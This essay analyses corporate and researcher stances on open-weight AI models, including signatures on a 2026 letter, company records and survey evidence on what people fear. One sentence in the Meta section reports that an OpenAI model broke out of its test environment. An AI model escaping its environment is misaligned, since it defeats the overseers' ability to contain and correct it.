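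**Microsoft**'s cloud business earns more when companies use more AI of any kind, as the consultancy SmarterX points out. Microsoft had a stronger reason to favour closed models while it held exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's most powerful ones. It gave up those rights in April 2026 (Transport Topics, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Models After Microsoft Ends Exclusivity*), three months before it signed.

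**Amazon** also rents out computing power and sells access to many companies' models. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, an Amazon director told Fortune (2025) that the company had built its strategy on the idea that no single model would meet every customer's needs. But Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Briefly's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Wants to Reassert Amazon's Cloud Dominance*.

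**OpenAI and Anthropic** mainly sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones put pressure on their prices. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that he welcomed Chinese models partly for that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, and investors would want to see that customers would keep paying. But a ban could also hurt them. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Forlini suggests that it may fear officials deciding which models a company can offer.

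A simple rule would be that companies selling chips and computing power sign the letter, while leading developers of closed models don't. Here is how it does for six companies:

| Company | Rule predicts | 24 July | By 28 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Sign | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Sign | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Sign | Absent | Signed |
| Google | Don't sign | Absent | Signed |
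| OpenAI | Don't sign | Absent | Signed |
| Anthropic | Don't sign | Absent | Absent |

The rule is right about five of the six businesses on 24 July but only four by 28 July. Guessing that all six would sign, without knowing anything about them, would have been right about five by the later date.

With only six companies, one debatable classification changes the result. Google sells computing power and publishes the open Gemma models, so the rule could just as reasonably predict that it would sign. The rule would then be right about four companies on 24 July and five by 28 July.

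Commercial interest can easily be made to explain any outcome, as in Amazon's case. Amazon signed the letter, which makes sense because it rents computers to people who run open models. If it hadn't signed, its stake in Anthropic would have seemed an equally good reason. Capital Brief reported that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said parts of the letter needed "further definition over time". His reservation could reflect the stake or honest doubts about a short letter.

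Signing the letter also committed nobody to publishing a model. The signatories asked the government to avoid *premature* restrictions, so they could still support later ones. A company could sign to avoid criticism and go on selling closed models as before. This makes the signatures a weak measure of stance, whatever one uses to predict them.

Some signatories had little to sell. EleutherAI, for example, whose founders feared both uncontrollable AI and corporate control of it, appears in Microsoft's copy of the letter. Its long-held beliefs about research and openness explain its signature better than commercial interest does.

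Company signatures also hide disagreements among their employees. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition asking for government help in developing ways to slow the automation of AI research. Willison counts 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some signatories worked for companies that had just defended open weights.

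### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules that should protect the public end up protecting the companies they apply to. Critics including David Sacks argue in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that safety rules for open models could lead to this by making it harder for competitors to release anything. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, thinks the dispute is mostly about money and market power, and that national security is an afterthought.

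Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says that this "has never been my goal". His statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban is compatible with the report that it sought restrictions on Chinese rivals. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would not ban open weights, but they would slow the developers who undercut Anthropic's prices. The Next Web also pointed out that in June, when Anthropic was defending its own access to the market after the Fable 5 order, it had made much the same argument as the letter. The Next Web considered this a contradiction that Anthropic's critics had mostly missed.

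A company is more likely to be sincere when it takes a position that works against its own interests. Anthropic proposed tests that would apply to its own models. It also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months, public reports and penalties for companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. The two companies make money in much the same way, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why they wanted different laws.

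A sceptic could reply that the rules would cost Anthropic relatively little. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* puts the company's value at $965 billion in May 2026, and a company of that size can afford extensive testing. Amodei tries to answer this by exempting less capable models, including those from startups and universities. The rules would still apply to large open developers such as Moonshot and Meta, which could also afford the tests but might find them harder to pass.

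The signatories also have interests in government policy. They ask for public investment in datasets and for more computing power for startups and researchers, and several of them sell computing power. Semafor reports that Nvidia is also arguing for looser export controls on chips, saying that sales keep China dependent on American infrastructure. Amodei wants tighter controls, which would lose Nvidia customers. Each side can therefore accuse the other of presenting its commercial interest as the national interest, but the accusation doesn't show which of them is right about attackers and defenders.

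### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's founders promised in December 2015 to share their research, but Ilya Sutskever qualified that promise in the January 2016 email described earlier. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful systems, because he feared what an unscrupulous builder might do with published work. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting researchers.

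The email is unusually good evidence because Sutskever wasn't writing for the public. Before OpenAI had a product, he was already describing an actor he feared, a technical belief about how fast AI might advance, and a practical benefit to the organisation. OpenAI therefore didn't need a new fear to move away from openness later.

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but sold access to GPT-3 in 2020. By then it had taken a large investment from Microsoft and needed something to sell. Keeping GPT-3 on its own servers also let it watch for misuse, so commercial interest and concern about private misusers could each explain the change. A reader could tell the two explanations apart only if OpenAI had kept a model closed at a loss or published one it could have sold.

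OpenAI published open weights again in 2025, with gpt-oss. By then other developers had released strong open models, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would be no more dangerous than these. Releasing open weights also had a commercial attraction. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's best closed models, but anyone could host an open one. CRN's *AWS CEO* reports that Amazon's cloud customers got gpt-oss immediately. They had to wait until April 2026 for the closed models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

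A change of belief is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's signature in July 2026, because the company was warning officials about powerful open models that same week. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and within two days the company signed.

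In between, on 23 July, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3's hacking abilities were significantly below those of leading closed models, as Axios noted. This may have reassured OpenAI about the model that had started the dispute. A more obvious change was that much of the industry had publicly taken the other side.

OpenAI's stance may hardly have changed. Before OpenAI signed the letter, a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was no argument against openness, and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. That is close to Amodei's proposal, so the two companies were asking the government for rather similar things even though they ended up on opposite sides of the letter.

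### Meta's record

Mark Zuckerberg's stated fear has changed much less than Meta's releases. Meta launched its open Llama models in 2023. In a 2024 essay that Fortune (2025) quotes, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

Mark Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote in a letter that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Meta then began to prioritise models it could keep closed and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

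On 10 August 2026, a little over two weeks after Meta signed the letter, Zuckerberg published a long essay in favour of openness. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks other people discuss. In the essay, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warns against control of superintelligence by a few people, businesses or governments, or by "AI itself". He names three of the four feared actors and treats concentrated control as the danger they share.

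Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) notes that the model can run on a computer with a single graphics card. A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October.

Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power can't explain why Meta became less open in 2025, because he expressed the same fear in 2024 and 2026. His warning about new safety problems is a technical belief that could explain Meta's caution. But it makes Meta's return to openness harder to explain, because models were more capable by then and an OpenAI model had just broken out of its test environment.

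Meta may have become more confident in its safeguards. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and says that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta published detailed results with the weights, but its full evaluation report was still to come, so outsiders couldn't check it before the weights were irreversibly released.

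Business reasons fit both of Meta's changes of stance. In 2025, Llama's poor results had reportedly made Zuckerberg question whether Meta's AI should stay open, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'*. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Falling behind can explain both a retreat from openness and a return to it, so it would have been little help in predicting either.

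A more specific account of Meta's commercial interest explains its change of stance better. In 2025 Meta was spending heavily on a new research group and could hope to build a model worth charging for. A year later its models still trailed the leaders', and it had less revenue to lose by giving one away and more to gain by standing out. Its other requests also suit a company that is behind. Zuckerberg wants the government to remove obstacles for American open models, and he defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle is more useful to a developer whose rivals have stronger models to learn from.

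Scott Alexander, who has no model to sell, also changed his stance and attributed the change mainly to a technical belief. Meta's reasons are harder to separate because its business changed each time its stance did. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If the board blocked a model that Meta had a commercial reason to publish, that would be much better evidence of a safety concern than anything in his essays.

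## What surveys show

Many companies and campaigners have something to gain from what they say about AI in public. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by asking thousands of individuals the same questions in private. A full test would need each person's main fear, technical beliefs and stance on open models, and no known survey covers all three.

However, researchers have tested a similar claim about American gun control, and the dispute over their results shows what could go wrong in a test about AI.

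### Guns and cultural outlook

Public debate about gun control is mostly about whether it saves lives. Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, thought people's positions depended more on how they believe society should be ordered. They used answers that 12,378 people gave to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, between 1988 and 2000. One question was whether respondents favoured a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun.

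Kahan and Braman used other answers from the same poll to build two scales of cultural outlook. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian and draws on attitudes to race, homosexuality, the armed forces and capital punishment. The other runs from individualist to solidarist, where solidarists believe in collective responsibility for other people's welfare. It draws on whether respondents wanted more or less spending on regulation and social programmes.

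They then ran two regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. The first included sex, race, religion, region, education, party, political orientation and fear of crime. The second added the two cultural scales. It predicted that, among people who were average in other respects, 44 percent of moderate individualists and 9 percent of moderate solidarists would oppose gun permits. On the other scale, it predicted that 21 percent of hierarchical people and 12 percent of egalitarians would oppose them.

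Kahan and Braman concluded that cultural outlook predicted people's positions better than any other characteristic, but this depends on how one combines the two cultural scales. In standardised units, being female had an effect of 0.38, the individualist scale 0.32 and the hierarchical scale 0.18. The two scales add up to 0.50, which is larger than the effect of sex, but adding them is only correct if the two outlooks always go together. If they were unrelated, their joint effect would be √(0.32² + 0.18²), or about 0.37, roughly the same as the effect of sex. Cultural outlook was clearly a better predictor than party or political orientation.

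Another problem with the individualist scale is that it partly measures the view it is meant to predict. Someone who wants less spending on regulation may well oppose gun permits because they are a regulation. Researchers studying AI would make the same mistake if they measured fear of corporations by asking whether companies should keep their best models to themselves.

### What the critics said

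Fremling and Lott (2003), in *The Surprising Finding That "Cultural Worldviews" Don't Explain People's Views*, pointed out that adding the cultural scales raised the share of variation the model explained from 6.4 to only 8.0 percent. Some of the unexplained 92 percent might reflect what people had read or heard. Kahan and Braman had not measured this, so they couldn't show that information mattered less than culture. Lott had a stake in the question because he had written a well-known statistical book about guns and crime, but the objection is good.

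In *Fact-free gun policy?*, Cook and Jens Ludwig accepted that culture influences people's views and asked why facts couldn't too. National surveys in the late 1990s had found that 82 percent of Americans wanted handguns registered but only about 37 percent wanted a general ban on them. Most gun owners supported registration and several other moderate measures. A person's outlook can't fully explain why he supports one kind of gun control and opposes another. Similarly, someone who wants safety tests for open models may oppose a ban on them, and a survey that offered only "for" or "against" would miss this.

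Kahan and Braman (2003) replied in *Caught in the Crossfire* that a small share of explained variation can still matter. Suppose 64 percent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 36 percent of those who don't. Any doctor would want to prescribe the drug, even though it explains only about 8 percent of the variation in survival. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the cultural scales because 8 percent sounds small. But the same argument would apply equally well to any other weak predictor, including information, if someone had measured it.

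They also said that the 1.6-point increase understates the importance of culture, because characteristics like race and region partly stand in for it. Once they added the scales, being black or living in the South no longer had a significant effect. They may be right, but they didn't publish a regression with only the cultural scales, so their figures don't show how much culture explains in total.

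Kahan and Braman acknowledged that their evidence against the power of facts was circumstantial. They reasoned that people with different outlooks would not reach such different conclusions if they simply weighed the evidence, because there was no reason to think they had different information. That last step is doubtful. Fremling and Lott noted that people's attitudes affect where they get information, so individualists and solidarists may well have come across different facts.

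Some of the reply's evidence came from California, which ran advertisements attacking the tobacco industry and then replaced them with ones about health. The decline in smoking then slowed and eventually reversed. Kahan and Braman took this as a sign that people respond more to the moral standing of tobacco companies than to facts about the harm from cigarettes. This is the evidence in the exchange that comes closest to the claim about feared actors. But nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so something else may have caused the change, and a decision to smoke is not a view about policy.

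The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes the 2003 study as a pilot that a much larger survey later extended. *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* (2005) gives a more precise conclusion, that evidence can change people's minds about a gun policy only after they come to see the policy as compatible with their values. If something similar is true of open models, technical evidence could still matter a great deal to people who no longer think a policy would help the actor they fear.

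### What worries AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers asked about both worries and openness, but nobody has yet published a comparison of the two. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses in June and July 2024 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

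Most of these categories describe a type of harm without specifying who would cause it. Even "malicious use", which officially covers criminals and members of the public, has a sample answer that blames "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". This respondent feared three of the four actors, and added that rogue superintelligent AI was not the worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular use, so it is often unclear whom they had in mind.

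A rough regrouping of the categories gives a different impression from the headline figures:

| Feared actor | Closest categories | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private misusers | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Corporations | Power concentration, profit-driven development, tech companies | Up to 9.2% |
| The AI itself | Alignment and control, existential risk | Up to 7.4% |
| Governments | Geopolitics | 0.2% |

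The combined figures are upper limits because one answer could fall into several categories. By these figures, corporations worry researchers almost as much as malicious users do, although power concentration alone accounts for only 3.9 percent. The figure for governments is almost certainly too low, because some people who wrote about privacy, manipulation or malicious use were probably thinking of a state. Checking this would require rereading the answers.

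O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers whether advanced AI models should be open-source, and most agreed. The team deliberately didn't define the term, so some respondents may have been thinking only of open weights. Most researchers also worried about the technology industry's influence over research priorities. Both views could be common without being connected. If 70 percent of people held each view and the two were unrelated, 49 percent would still hold both.

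The published analysis relates people's worries to their sex, employer, general optimism, view of the public and belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, but not to their answer on open source. The same people answered both questions, so O'Donovan and colleagues could make this comparison without a new survey. About 394 people gave an answer about malicious use and 145 gave one about power concentration. If nearly all of them also answered the question on open source, the comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points between the two groups, but could easily miss a much smaller one.

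The results on AGI show why the comparison has to use individual answers. Extinction or alignment was the top worry of 5 percent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable and 1 percent of those who didn't. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These findings don't show that the same people held both views. About 95 percent of the first group named some other worry, so the researchers who wanted speed may have been entirely different people from those who worried most about extinction or alignment.

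The sample also probably leans towards openness. About 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, where many people need open models for their own work. Only 7.6 percent of those invited responded, and they did so before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models a major political issue.

An earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It is less useful here, even for measuring fear of the AI itself, because a respondent who gave a high number could have had in mind an uncontrollable AI or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

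### Trust, and what researchers would publish

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in autumn 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They asked how much respondents would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2, while most Western technology companies received moderate scores. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the American public's score of 1.56 a year earlier.

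In the survey, 59 percent of respondents also agreed that institutions should hold a serious ethical discussion before publishing work that might do harm. Only 22 percent thought that researchers must always share a trained model, while 84 percent thought they must always share a general description of their methods. The question about trained models is close to one about open weights, although in 2019 it concerned much weaker systems.

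In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support review before publication. But neither answer predicted how openly they wanted to share research. Someone can want a discussion before each release and still expect most releases to go ahead. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure support for review or support for sharing.

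Zhang and colleagues didn't use trust as a predictor in either test. Doing so now would be hard, because each respondent rated only five organisations and three aspects of research, both chosen at random. Of the 143 people who answered about trained models, only about 40 would also have rated any particular company. Averaging each person's ratings across companies would help, but the researchers have not released individual answers, to protect respondents' privacy.

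Researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees trusted technology companies more than those with American degrees did. If distrust of companies makes people favour openness, the Chinese-educated group should have been less keen on sharing trained models, but they averaged slightly higher, at 3.67 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.25. This is only a small hint against that explanation, because the averages come from 18 and 30 people and the difference is well within what chance could produce.

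Distrust of a company is also an imperfect measure of fear. Facebook, the American company that researchers trusted least, later released Llama under its new name, Meta. A person who distrusted the company might have welcomed its models for reducing other companies' power, or avoided them because Meta made them. The list of organisations also couldn't be used to measure fear of private misusers such as terrorists, since asking how much people trust them to act in the public interest would reveal little.

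### Polls about open models

In two 2023 polls, pollsters asked directly about openness and got opposite results. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stricter regulation, polled 1,128 people and found 23 percent in favour of open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent against. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, polled business professionals and found that 75 percent wanted large language models to be open (Angert, 2023, in *Research*).

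The samples came from different countries and different parts of society, so the results don't contradict each other. Each sponsor also got the answer that suited it, perhaps partly because of the wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about "powerful" models, which draws attention to risks. OpenUK asked about benefits, and 70 percent of its respondents thought open models were important for creating "fair competition and sovereign AI capabilities in the UK". That phrase combines a worry about companies with a worry about dependence on other countries, and respondents who agreed might have cared about only one.

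The AI Policy Institute's question named a feared actor on each side of the argument. This was fair to both sides, but it means the poll can't show which actor people would have thought of unprompted. It also can't show how much either actor influenced their answers, because everyone read about both. The institute could have measured that influence by showing some people only one of the actors.

Both polls also date from 2023, before Chinese developers took the lead in open models and before an American order switched off a closed one. No known poll from 2025 or 2026 asks the same people both whom they fear and what they want done about open weights.

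### Why people disagree about AI risk

Other researchers have looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in general. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute described a project that brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the danger. The typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent in the sceptical group, and neither group moved far towards the other. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most narrow the gap. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

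The participants may have disagreed about many technical matters, each of which contributed a little, or about matters that nobody could settle by 2030, so this result doesn't show that facts have little to do with the disagreement. They were much closer about the long run. When they considered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the typical estimates were 40 and 30 percent. Many of the sceptics evidently regarded AI as dangerous but expected the danger to arrive later. A survey about open models would therefore need more than one or two technical questions. A researcher who asked only about the lag between open and closed models might find that the answers predicted little and wrongly conclude that technical beliefs don't matter.

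*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives more support to technical beliefs as the source of disagreement. It used language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The disagreement about existential risk came mainly from different beliefs about causes, especially whether designers can control a complex system's behaviour or whether it emerges in ways they can't plan. Differences in moral values played little part. This fits the suggestion by Bristow and colleagues that fear of the AI itself is largely a technical belief. Podcast guests are an unusual group, though, and people who agree on values in an interview may still disagree about which company or government to trust.

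Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed 3,555 research papers in 2026 and found that AI safety researchers focus on misuse, while AI ethics researchers focus on power. With so many papers, a few prominent authors are unlikely to account for the difference. But a paper's subject doesn't reliably show what its author fears. A researcher may study misuse because a grant pays for it, and someone who studies concentrated power may still want some models withheld.

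### A survey that could settle the matter

A decisive survey would start with an open question about who is most likely to do serious harm with AI, before any mention of open models. Two people who didn't know the respondents' stances would sort the answers by actor. The rest of the questionnaire would cover four subjects:

- **Fears:** How much harm does the respondent expect over the next ten years from criminals and terrorists, companies, the respondent's own government, foreign governments, and AI systems acting on their own, if nobody publishes any more powerful models?
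- **Technical beliefs:** How much would an open model improve a beginner's chance of success at a laboratory task? Does wider access help attackers or defenders more? How long would safeguards survive fine-tuning? Would customers leave closed developers if a good open model appeared?
- **Stance:** Should the government promote, leave alone, test, restrict or ban open weights for a small translation model, for a model as good as the best closed one, and for a model that gives beginners real help with biological weapons?
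- **Other explanations:** Where does the respondent work, what does he or she own shares in, and what are his or her political views?

The question about customers isn't strictly technical, but leaving it out would make people like Howard and Whittaker look more alike than they are. Respondents would answer the questions about stance a few weeks after the other questions, to reduce the pressure to make their answers consistent.

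The survey would need at least two samples. One would be the general public in several countries, because a fear of governments means different things in the United States, France and Iran. Many of these people will never have thought about open weights and may make up an opinion on the spot. The other sample would be people who take part in the debate, such as AI researchers, security specialists, officials and the staff who write submissions like those to the NTIA. They would answer anonymously, so that company employees have less reason to repeat their employer's official position.

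To compare predictors, the researchers would fit their models to some of the respondents and then guess the stances of the rest. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Information used | Stances guessed correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Background only | 50% |
| Background and fears | 62% |
| Background and technical beliefs | 58% |
| All three | 66% |

Here, fears alone improve the guesses by 12 points and technical beliefs alone by 8. Together they improve them by 16 points rather than 20, because the two overlap. Fears add 8 points once technical beliefs are included, and technical beliefs add 4 once fears are included. Publishing all four rows would prevent a repeat of the argument over Kahan and Braman's 1.6 points, because readers could see how much each predictor improves the guesses alone and how much it adds to the other.

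The comparison would be unfair if the survey measured one predictor more reliably than the other. Suppose fears and technical beliefs each have a true correlation of 0.5 with stance. If the questions about fears have a reliability of 0.81 (where 1 means no random error) and those about technical beliefs only 0.36, the observed correlations would be 0.5 × √0.81 = 0.45 and 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.30. Fears would appear to predict stance better only because people answered those questions more consistently. The researchers should ask some questions twice, estimate the reliability of each set and correct for the difference.

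Even a good comparison of this kind can't show that people's fears cause their stances on open models, so the survey should include an experiment. Every participant would read about a new model that could help someone shut down a country's electricity grid for a week. Only the culprit would vary: a criminal gang, a large company, the participant's own government, a foreign government or an AI system acting on its own. Participants would then say whether the developer should publish the model's weights.

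Changing the culprit could also change what people assume about the effects of release. They may expect published weights to help a gang but weaken a company. To separate this assumption from the effect of the culprit itself, a third of participants would read that publication doubles the chance of an attack, a third that it halves the chance, and a third would read no estimate. If the culprit still made a difference among people who read and believed the same estimate, the actor would matter in its own right. If it made a difference only among those who read no estimate, the fear would depend on what people believe release does.

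This makes 15 versions of the story. With 400 people reading each, the experiment would need 6,000 participants and could usually detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between any two versions. Recruiting that many people is feasible for the public but probably not for specialists, who might have to read a simpler set of versions with only the gang and the company.

A short story about a blackout is also a weak substitute for a fear someone has held for years. The researchers could address this by surveying the same specialists every year. Some specialists would change their stance, as Scott Alexander did, and the researchers could then use the earlier answers to see whether their fears or their technical beliefs had changed first.
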